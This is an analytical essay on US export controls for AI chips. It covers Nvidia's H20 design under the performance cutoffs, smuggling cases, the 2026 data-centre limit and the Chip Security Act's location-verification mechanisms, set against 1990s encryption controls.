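Nvidia designed the H20 to fall into the last row. The chip performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

296 × 8 = 2,368,

which is 32 points, or 1.3 percent, below 2,400. That was not enough by itself, since a chip with a TPP of 2,368 also has to keep its density below 3.2. Its die must therefore be larger than

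2,368 ÷ 3.2 = 740 square millimetres.

The H20 uses the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100, with many processing units switched off, and its performance density is about 2.9. A smaller die with the same speed would have been cheaper to make, but its higher density would have required a notification.

At a TPP of 2,400, the density limit falls to 1.6, and a chip would need a die larger than 1,500 square millimetres to stay under it. Chip factories cannot normally print a single die much larger than 850 square millimetres. In practice, 2,400 was therefore the limit for a single-die chip, and Nvidia designed one just below it.

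In 2022 Nvidia kept its chips' processing speed but cut their interconnect bandwidth. In 2023 the bureau no longer limited interconnect bandwidth, so Nvidia restored it and cut processing speed instead.

| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB per second) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
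| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |

Neither rule limited memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads from its own memory, and the H20 has more of it than the H100. A language model reads a large share of its stored parameters to produce each new piece of text, so memory bandwidth often limits its speed once it is in use. When it does, the H20 can be almost a fifth faster than the H100. For training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck, a buyer needs nearly seven H20s to match the peak speed of one H100. The 2023 cutoff was therefore fairly strict on training but very loose on the use of finished models, and that use became a larger part of AI computing over the next two years.

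In response to reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, the bureau also extended the licence requirement to companies with Chinese parents and to many more destinations, 43 countries by Mondaq's count.

Some public comments repeated the software industry's 1990s arguments. A member of Congress relayed a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace the American goods that the controls excluded. Other commenters asked for more notice before new rules took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts. Stockpiling was hardly a concern with encryption software, because a customer needed only one copy of a program.

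### Whether smuggling replaced the legal design-arounds

One criticism of the 2023 revision is that it drove Chinese buyers from legal substitutes to smugglers. The revision certainly gave them a stronger incentive to buy smuggled chips. While Nvidia could sell the H800, a Chinese company could legally buy a chip as fast as the H100 and had little reason to pay a smuggler's premium. After November 2023, its best legal choice had 15 percent of the H100's peak speed.

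The available estimates are consistent with this account but don't prove it. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. No comparable estimate exists for the year the H800 was on sale, so nobody can measure the increase in smuggling.

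Prosecutions provide firmer evidence that smuggling happened, but not of how much. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, some of which authorities intercepted. At typical prices, that is several thousand chips. In a connected case, prosecutors alleged that workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over shipments that included 400 A100s.

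In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York brought a larger case, charging three people over servers that a company in Southeast Asia had bought from an American manufacturer for about $2.5 billion. According to the charges, many of the servers went on to China, and non-working replicas took their place at inspections. If so, an inspector could not have detected the diversion by counting machines.

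Evidence in *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) suggests that smuggling operated alongside legal design-arounds rather than simply replacing them. The paper argues that Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, powered its Hunyuan-Large model with H20s, which it could buy legally. It also found Chinese companies using restricted chips. It argues that controls on hardware were futile because better software and model design had let Chinese developers get so much from weaker chips.

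The Tencent example is good evidence against the word "replaced" but much weaker evidence that the cutoffs are futile. Tencent trained a model on H20s, but this does not show that it could do so as cheaply or as often as an American rival with H100s. A customer who needs nearly seven times as many chips also needs more servers, cables and electricity. Anyone who wanted to use a cluster to get around the computer limits of the 1990s faced the same kinds of extra costs.

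### The H20 licence of 2025 and the H200 rule of January 2026

Nvidia could export the H20 to China without a licence for less than a year and a half. In April 2025 it disclosed that the government now required a licence for exports to China of the H20 and of any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Officials imposed the requirement by letter and left the published limits unchanged, so the H20 needed a licence even though it was still below every limit in the 2023 rule. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders.

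The US government reversed course in July, when Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant the licences. In August the company agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then Beijing was discouraging purchases, and its influence on demand began to matter as much as US limits on supply. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip.

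President Trump went further in December and announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent. The January 2026 rule carried out part of that decision. For exports from the United States to China, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

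The H200 fits easily, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists AMD's MI325X with a TPP of 20,919, which is only 0.4 percent below the limit. AMD had been selling the chip since 2024 and had not trimmed it to meet the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security names both products in the rule as examples of what the new policy covers. Officials set the 2026 limits to include chips already on sale, whereas in 2022 and 2023 they set limits first and Nvidia then designed chips to fit under them.

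They also made it hard to design a new chip to fit what was still allowed. The new review covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule came out. Exports of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. A successor to the H20 could not qualify, because a chip made only for China has no American customers.

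To protect American buyers, the exporter must also certify that its sales to China will not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for them. Measuring the chip cannot show whether the exporter has met these quotas and supply guarantees.

Oddly, the rule can be stricter on a Chinese company's data centre abroad than on one in China. An American exporter who wants to send H200s to a Chinese company's data centre in China can ask for case-by-case review. If the same company wants the chips for a data centre in Malaysia, officials still apply a presumption of denial. The bureau expected the rule to add about 100 licence applications a year, compared with the 1,600 it had predicted from the new chip controls in 2022.

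### Chips made in China

The H20 was slower than China's best AI chip, Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has a TPP of about 12,000, five times the H20's and three quarters of the H200's. By peak speed alone, chips available from foreign makers had passed the 2023 export limits by 2025. But peak speed overstates the Ascend's actual performance, as DeepSeek's comparison with the H100 suggested.

Huawei has made up for slower chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system combines 384 Ascend 910Cs for a total TPP of about 4.6 million, compared with 2.6 million for Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack. Huawei's system has nearly 1.8 times the peak speed, but it needs more than five times as many chips and, by outside estimates, about four times the electricity.

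Huawei's greater weakness is quantity. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year, falling to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The analysis favours the controls, and its forecasts depend on assumptions about how many working chips Chinese factories can make. But Huawei, unlike encryption sellers outside the United States, faces a production bottleneck, because the United States and its allies also restrict the machines that make advanced chips and the fast memory that goes with them. Huawei can't increase production simply by spending more, so the projected decline relative to Nvidia is plausible.

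Some of the dies in Huawei's chips came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which made them for another Chinese designer, apparently without knowing where they would go. Researchers found one inside an Ascend processor in 2024. A factory works with only the design and the die, while TPP depends on the finished product, so the factory may not be able to tell whether the chip will exceed the limit. The bureau now requires factories to presume that certain advanced chips exceed it unless they can show otherwise. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes how the November 2026 rule removed two ways of rebutting that presumption for designers from China and other listed countries, who generally need the bureau's approval.

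American officials have also tried to limit demand for Huawei's chips. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that the bureau warned that using a Huawei Ascend chip anywhere in the world "risks violating" American export law. The bureau reasoned that the chips probably depend on American technology. In the 1990s the United States had no similar claim over a cipher that an Australian wrote in Australia.

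### Rented computing and the data-centre limit of November 2026

A Chinese company could also use an American chip without importing it, by renting time on one abroad. In *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 podcast discussion published by ChinaTalk, the industry analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top cloud customer of Oracle and Google. He estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and attributed much of it to ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

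Renting computing capacity appeared to be legal. The bureau had long advised that selling it was not an export, because the provider did not ship or transmit anything to the user (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). In October 2023 the bureau asked cloud companies to comment on possible rules. In May 2025 it said that a data centre training AI models for Chinese companies was a warning sign, since the work might serve a military purpose, but it did not impose a general licence requirement.

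The Biden administration had tried to limit the total computing power sent abroad. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and capped what many of them could receive. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The interim rule released on November 16, 2026, and effective three days later, formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and replaces it with a narrower limit.

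The new limit applies to data centres in any foreign country. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country. The bureau adds up the TPP of the chips involved.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
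|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

For comparison, the diffusion rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, before it needed a licence.

Separate sites count together if they share work as a single pool, even if only a digital network connects them. This differs sharply from the computer limits of the 1990s, which did not count the machines in an ordinary cluster together. The 2022 chip rule had already limited supercomputers in China, but only those that reached 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or twice that at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet.

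Checking compliance with the new limit requires knowing who a data centre's customers are. According to National Law Review, a chip seller has to obtain the data centre's checks on its clients, including who owns or controls them. If the centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the seller knew of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt first. If a centre later starts to provide more than the permitted amount of computing to Chinese companies, the change counts as a new transfer and the operator needs a licence, even if the chips have been there for years.

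Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the limit can also apply indirectly, when a data centre rents to a company from a permitted country that trains AI models for a Chinese one. Systems that only rank or recommend products and content are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement. A social media company could therefore use the exemption to run its recommendation system on chips abroad, but not to run a system that writes text.

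The bureau also added controls against physical diversion. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has an American headquarters or parent and the supplier files monthly reports. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule cites a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these countries. A similar requirement covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. Shortly before, Malaysia's trade minister had said the country's data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

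By counting the computing power of data centres, officials have in effect conceded that a limit on each chip controls only physical shipments across a border. The 2023 limits could keep H100s out of Shanghai while a company there used thousands of them in Malaysia. The new rule also considers total computing power, which the density measure had addressed only when a designer split a chip into smaller ones.

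The per-chip cutoffs still matter because they determine which chips the bureau counts toward the total. WilmerHale describes the total as the sum of the advanced chips and listed equipment in a group. A data centre full of H20s, each below the 2023 cutoffs, would therefore seem to add nothing to it, even though 5,068 of them have a combined TPP of more than 12 million.

Companies can also stay within a data-centre limit by splitting their computing across sites. A Chinese company could rent 757 H200s from each of two operators, as long as the two sites did not share work. This would be awkward for training one large model but practical for answering users' questions, which separate sites can do independently.

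Even one such site could do a lot. Running continuously, 757 H200s would supply the 2.788 million chip-hours of DeepSeek's V3 run in

2,788,000 ÷ 757 = 3,683 hours,

or about five months, if they did as much work an hour as the H800s. DeepSeek's own cluster of 2,048 chips had a TPP of 32 million, well above the limit, and finished in about two months. The limit would therefore slow a project of that size without preventing it. It would do much more against the largest training runs of 2026, which need many times as much computing.

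The new limit doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because chips that stay in the country aren't exported. A Chinese company that can't rent enough computing in Johor might still rent it in Virginia.

It is also uncertain whether the bureau has the power to do all this. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote computing, and that Congress has not passed the bill. The bureau presents part of the new policy as a clarification, saying that the 2023 ban on exporting chips "for" a Chinese company always covered a foreign data centre where such a company used more than half of the computing. It has invited companies that read the ban differently to report their own violations. Cloud companies that relied on the older advice have a strong reason to contest the bureau's reading. Data centres that already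 exceed the 12 million limit have 90 days from November 19, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

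## Cutoffs that decide which AI chips must carry a tracking feature

A company that sells AI chips to a data centre in Malaysia now has to know who uses them, but it may be unable to tell whether they are still in the country. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require exporters of AI chips above a performance cutoff to use some method of confirming that the chips had not gone to China or another prohibited destination.

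Senator Tom Cotton's *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced in May, would have required location verification on every covered chip within 180 days. Four Republicans and four Democrats sponsored the House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) a week later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*.

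Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. By July the Senate's version was due to include it, along with two other bills on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). In November, the Korea Times reported that the Democratic leader in the House wanted to keep all three, and that the White House had discussed them with lawmakers but had not endorsed them (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

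On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach the bills. The reporter Maggie Eastland wrote the next day that negotiators had made few changes and might release the final text within days. Congress still had to pass the whole package, as it has every year for half a century.

### Which chips the bill covers

The bill covers chips in export class 3A090 and computers in class 4A090. It contains no performance figure, so the numbers come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's definition of 3A090. Those limits date from October 2023 and in practice cover any single-die chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more, and some slower ones with small dies. U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the House defence bill in June, also lists class 5A002.z,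 for encryption equipment that reaches the AI limits.

Because the bill borrows the bureau's definition, any change in the export limits would also change which chips need tracking. If officials raised the limits because faster chips had become common, older chips below the new limits would no longer need tracking, even if smugglers were still moving them. Commerce could also add products that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar", so a maker couldn't be sure that a chip just below the limits was exempt.

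The tracking requirement would apply to exports to every foreign country, including close allies that can buy the same chips without a licence. The bill's requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States. Commerce could vary the requirements by region and company. The bill exempts ordinary computer processors, chips that mainly direct network traffic, and chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres.

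### Inspections, attestations and location signals

A covered chip would need what the bill calls a chip security mechanism. Despite the name, the mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip. The June version accepts four kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce trusts (an American company must also show that it securely controls the chips' operation, repair and disposal);
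- location signals, in which a chip answers a trusted server at a known place;
- anything else that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a prohibited destination.

The first two were not in Cotton's bill, but a July 2025 draft from the U.S. Congress already listed them as alternatives to location signals. Other parts of the bill also became weaker.

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
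|---|---|---|
| First requirement | location verification | any accepted mechanism |
| Deadline for it | 180 days | one year |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Ways to alter the working of a stolen chip | officials must study them | no such study |
| Stronger mechanisms, if officials find suitable ones | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
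| Waiver | none | if the requirement harms American competitiveness and other conditions are met |

Rehman (2026), a self-described non-lawyer who wants the bill to pass, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner could move incriminating equipment before a scheduled inspection. Nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice for this reason. The objection is sound, since American prosecutors already allege that smugglers used non-working replicas to deceive inspectors. The bill doesn't rule out surprise inspections, so Commerce could fix the problem in its regulations.

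Rehman also thinks the deadlines are much too late. The dates below assume the bill becomes law at the end of December 2026.

| Step | Time allowed after enactment | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on possible mechanisms | 210 days | late July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | late September 2027 |
| Final rule and first requirement | one year | end of December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | two years | end of December 2028 |
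| Requirement for stronger mechanisms, if Commerce wants one | two years after the assessment | end of December 2030 |

A chip shipped in early 2027 might never need a mechanism unless its owner moved it to another country or transferred it to someone else. The first requirement also covers only techniques feasible on the day the bill becomes law, so Commerce could not use it to force companies to invent better ones.

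The government's own costs would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that Commerce would need ten more staff, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. The office also expects companies that don't need a licence to spend less than $214 million a year answering Commerce's requests for information. It did not count what licence holders would spend on the mechanisms themselves, one of the main costs that chipmakers worry about, because the law entitles nobody to a licence.

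### How timed signals locate a chip

ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* predicts that location verification will become the main method. GeoComply sells location-checking services, so it would benefit from that. The method relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light.

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
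2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the signature at once.
3. The server checks that the signature came from the right chip and measures how long the exchange took.

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre. The signal has to go both ways, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than

200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100*t* kilometres.

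If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. It could be in the Malaysian state of Johor but not on the Chinese island of Hainan, roughly 2,000 kilometres away. A round trip to Hainan takes at least 20 milliseconds through fibre, and would take about 13 even over a radio link at the speed of light.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so cheating on the timing can only make the chip seem farther away. A slow reply proves very little, because the chip might be in China or the signal might have taken a long route through a busy network. The operator of the system therefore needs landmarks close to honest customers to clear them. Clearing them is hardest near a border. Hanoi is roughly 150 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would have to receive a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to prove that the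 chip had not crossed the border.

The method also depends on the chip's key remaining secret, because only a device with the key can produce the signature needed to pass the test. Anyone who copied the key could put an ordinary computer near the landmark to answer for a chip in Shenzhen. The key is much harder to copy if it is kept inside the chip than if it is kept in a file on the server.

Timing locates the chip but not its user. A chip in Johor would pass the location test even if a company in Shanghai were renting it.

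### The industry's objections and Nvidia's own tracking

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and co-sponsor of the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia staff who had discussed the technical questions with him responded "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

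Foster said that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not answer requests for comment. He also wanted the bill to pass. But Nvidia's later decisions support his account. In December 2025, three months before the association's objection, the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in.

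On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool is free and already monitors more than 100,000 chips. Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud companies in the region had to join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners.

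The announcement came three days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate about the diversion of its chips. The Standard describes it as a notable shift by a company that had long resisted tighter controls. The announcement weakens the claim that tracking might be infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate. It is much less clear how well the tool works against customers who want to evade it.

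TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that an open-source program on the customer's server sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud service. For the two newest generations of chips, the tool also checks cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. The older H100 and H200, the chips in the $160 million smuggling case, don't get this check. Nvidia had not explained how it would verify locations during audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says that the tool uses communication delays as well as server data, which would make it a version of the timing method.

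Nvidia also had not disclosed any penalty for customers who refused, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It promised to continue physical checks at customers' sites. A private requirement like this can start sooner than a government rule, but Nvidia can drop it when political pressure fades.

### The dispute over backdoors

In July 2025, just after American officials let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips to China, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company and asked whether the chips contained backdoors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*. A backdoor is a way around a product's security that its maker has built in. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that the regulators were particularly concerned about "tracking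 and positioning".

Nvidia answered that August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in English and Chinese. In it, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied that the company's chips had any such features and urged American officials not to require them. His main historical example was the Clipper chip, the government's 1993 encryption chip with keys for investigators. He wrote that Clipper had fundamental flaws and created central weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, and that the mere existence of government backdoors made users trust their systems less.

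Clipper is a good example of the damage to trust but a weaker example of the security risk, because its best-known flaw worked against the government. In 1994 Matt Blaze found that users could keep the strong encryption and escape surveillance by forging the field that let investigators recover a key. If a tracking feature failed in the same way, smugglers could send false locations, but outsiders would not gain control of the owner's chips.

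Critics of the bill have described more serious failures. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that an attacker could use the mechanism to locate American military or government systems, or to disable chips. The warning about disabling chips relied on a passage in the original Senate bill that required officials to study ways of altering illegally acquired chips.

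The June 2026 version dropped that study. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, overstates the protection when it claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. Under the June text, the bill cannot be read as directing Commerce to require a kill switch or a feature that would meaningfully weaken a chip's security. Commerce's other powers are unchanged, and a chipmaker could still add such a feature voluntarily.

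Nvidia's position has become harder to distinguish from the one it criticised. Reber had contrasted hardware backdoors with "optional software features, controlled by the user". Fleet Intelligence is software whose code customers can inspect, but it is no longer optional for foreign neoclouds.

China voiced its suspicions about the H20 before any American law required tracking, and the bill might not cover that chip, which falls below the limits for class 3A090. So the proposal alone may have hurt foreign trust. But Beijing was also pushing its companies to buy Chinese chips instead of American ones, and its questions to Nvidia would have helped with that whether or not officials believed there was a backdoor.

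### How the incentives differ from key recovery

Chip tracking mainly benefits the American government, as key recovery did in 1996. Owners also benefit, because Fleet Intelligence monitors their equipment for faults. In this respect it resembles the "recoverable" products of 1998, which gave police access through functions that companies already wanted. But an owner who only wants to monitor faults doesn't need to prove the chips' location to anyone outside the company.

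Owners can remove a program from their servers, just as users of Lotus Notes could alter the software to omit the government's part of the key. But an altered copy of Notes could still work, and the government would learn of the change only if it intercepted a message and failed to read it. When a chip stops reporting, the seller can notice immediately and ask why. The bill would also let Commerce keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, although Rehman points out that it wouldn't require this.

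The bill would not require a kill switch, so a smuggled chip could keep working in China after it stopped responding. The feature would deter smuggling mainly because companies that handled the chip could be prosecuted or lose future supplies. Those risks would do little to deter a shell company set up for a single shipment.

Some people therefore want features built into the hardware. One proposal, called flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), would put a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would check the chip's work against a set of rules and could block work that broke them. For instance, it might limit how many chips could train a model together. Countries could also use it to show one another that they were keeping an agreement, without revealing their models.

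FlexHEG would prevent misuse instead of reporting it, but would also give whoever controlled the rules much more power over the owner's computer, which is close to what Reber warned against. The first requirement in the June bill could not lead to flexHEG, because the bill doesn't direct Commerce to require physical changes for location verification or features that hinder a chip's functions. Foster has said he will propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. A system would verify the licence before the chip could connect.

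Buyers who dislike tracking have fewer alternatives than buyers who disliked key recovery did. A foreign company in 1997 could choose among hundreds of encryption products from other countries. A company that wants large numbers of untracked AI chips today has to compete for Huawei's limited production, and American officials have warned that using those chips may break US law. Chinese buyers have the strongest reason to refuse tracking, but Nvidia would lose little if they did. According to Eastland, Nvidia had already stopped selling H200s to China and told investors to expect no revenue from the country. Eastland also reports that Nvidia had recently earned $2.4 billion in three months from less advanced chips sold to the region, however.

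The bill would require Commerce to assess foreign competitors' chips every year. Commerce could waive the tracking requirement if enough of those chips were on the market and the requirement unduly burdened American companies, conflicted with national security, and left a problem that other export powers could not solve. This exception is narrow, but munitions law had made no allowance for foreign availability.

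Key recovery exposed the contents of a user's messages, but a location signal needs to reveal only which chip responded and how quickly, so it would not give officials anyone's AI model or customer data. Fleet Intelligence sends Nvidia more data, including how the equipment is performing, which might show a competitor how heavily a company was using its chips. A central service with data on many companies would be a valuable target, like the single private key for Notes.

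### Designing a chip below the tracking line

A maker could avoid the tracking requirement by designing a chip just below the limits for class 3A090, as Nvidia did with the H20 for a different reason. But the maker has much less incentive to do this than under a sales ban, which leaves the slower chip as the only one it can sell. It can still sell the fast chip if it adds tracking, so slowing the chip down makes sense only if customers value being untracked more than the speed they lose.

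Lowering the TPP of a large-die chip from 2,500 to 2,399 would reduce its speed by only 4 percent, which some makers might accept. An H200 would have to lose 85 percent of its speed to get below 2,400, and a B300 more than 95 percent. Few honest customers would accept such a loss to avoid running a free program, but more might if the feature were expensive or made the chip less useful, as flexHEG could.

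The bill exempts products outside the data-centre market, however fast they are. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP of about 5,300, exceeds the main export limit of 4,800 but would probably not need tracking, even though people can use such cards to run AI models. A maker might be tempted to sell more of its products as gaming or workstation equipment, since relabelling them could be cheaper than slowing them down. Commerce would then have to judge what a chip was really for, a question that a numerical cutoff was supposed to avoid.

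Some makers might instead want their chips to carry the feature, if it made the chips easier to export. The 2025 Senate bill expressed the hope that better detection of smuggling would allow "increased flexibility in export controls", with larger and quicker shipments to friendly countries. The June version would require Commerce to send Congress any recommendations it had for easing the rules on where chips with a mechanism could go.

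This is a much weaker offer than the December 1996 one, which let companies export 56-bit products as soon as they promised key recovery. Chipmakers would have to supply tracking first and might get nothing in return. But they couldn't collect the reward and then fail to produce the feature, which is what most companies with key recovery plans did.

Since November 2026 suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to most buyers in Malaysia. An American reseller with a regional office there told Martin that even customers who had passed its checks now faced another layer of compliance, and that it would adopt Fleet Intelligence if the program could help get them approved. Licence terms that favoured customers running the program would give them a reason to keep it running, because they could lose their next shipment if they removed it. Such terms would also make a flaw in the feature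 more serious, since officials would have approved larger shipments on the assumption that they could trace them.

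## Where the precedent fits AI chips and where it breaks

Key-length limits and chip cutoffs are more alike than the products they cover. Anyone can copy a program with a longer key at no cost, but getting more computing power requires more chips.

### The cost of crossing the line

A browser patched with Fortify went from 40 secret bits to 128. That multiplied the work of a brute-force search by

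2^(128 − 40) = 2^88, or about 3 × 10^26.

The patch was free for every user, but a company that wants ten times the computing power of one chip needs about ten such chips, plus the servers, cables and electricity to run them.

An encryption limit therefore had to be almost perfect to keep strong encryption from a determined buyer, while a chip limit can restrict how much computing a rival has even if many chips get through. If officials stop 99 of every 100 attempts to take a program out of the country, the program still reaches a foreign file server, where anyone abroad can copy it. If they stop 99 of every 100 chips, foreign buyers get one percent of what they wanted.

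Chips lose this advantage when their limits are in software. Nvidia lets its data-centre chips exchange data directly with one another, but on gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 it blocks this in the driver, the program that operates the card. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes how the start-up Tiny Corp reverse-engineered the driver and released a version without the block in June 2024. Like Fortify, the new driver was free to copy and turned on something the product could already do, but it could not add arithmetic units to the card.

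### Why weak chips add up and weak keys do not

A user of export software might have hoped to get 80-bit protection by encrypting every message twice, with two different 40-bit keys. This adds very little. An attacker who knows a short piece of the message, such as a standard opening phrase, can work from both ends:

1. Encrypt the known phrase under every possible first key and store the 2^40 results.
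2. Decrypt the intercepted version of the phrase under every possible second key, and look up each result in the store.
3. When a result matches, test that pair of keys on another piece of the message to rule out a coincidence.

The attack takes 2^40 + 2^40 = 2^41 steps, compared with 2^80 for trying every pair of keys, so the second encryption adds only one bit of security. The attacker needs roughly 14 terabytes of memory if each stored result and its key take 13 bytes. That requirement was a serious obstacle in 1995, but the data would fit on a few hard disks today. The same attack is why triple DES with three 56-bit keys counts as 112 bits instead of 168.

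In the 1990s, combining computers helped the people breaking encryption keys, who split the search among thousands of machines. Combining AI chips instead helps the buyer whom the limit is supposed to restrain.

A large training run shows how far this goes. The abandoned diffusion rule would have controlled the weights of closed AI models (the numbers a model learns in training) if training took more than 10^26 operations, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, explain. Consider a run five times that size. If it lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, and the chips average 40 percent of their peak speed, their combined peak has to be

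5 × 10^26 ÷ (7,776,000 × 0.4) = 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second.

| | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed, trillion operations a second | 989.5 | 148 |
| Chips needed | about 160,000 | about 1.1 million |
| Servers needed, at eight chips each | about 20,000 | about 136,000 |

On paper, a buyer can replace each H200 with 6.7 H20s. That calculation leaves out several factors, including memory, which favours the weaker chip. Gupta and colleagues call memory the most significant limit on training large models and note that an H20 has 96 gigabytes, compared with 80 on the usual H100. Seven H20s therefore have more than eight times as much memory as one H100.

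Splitting the same run among nearly seven times as many H20s would slow each chip down, because it would do less arithmetic between exchanges of data. Breakdowns would also be more frequent with so many more parts. If these delays reduced the H20s to 30 percent of their peak speed, the run would need more than 1.4 million of them.

Power and price also favour the faster chip. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing a consultancy, put a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion and 130 to 180 megawatts. By those figures, which are for newer chips from 2026, the H200 cluster would cost roughly $5 billion to $8 billion and need 210 to 290 megawatts. Even if an H20 used half as much electricity as one of those newer chips, 1.1 million of them would need about 700 to 980 megawatts. To match the H200 cluster on price, each H20 and its share of the servers, network and building would have to cost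 about 15 percent as much as an H200 and its share. That is unlikely, because servers and buildings for slower chips aren't proportionally cheaper.

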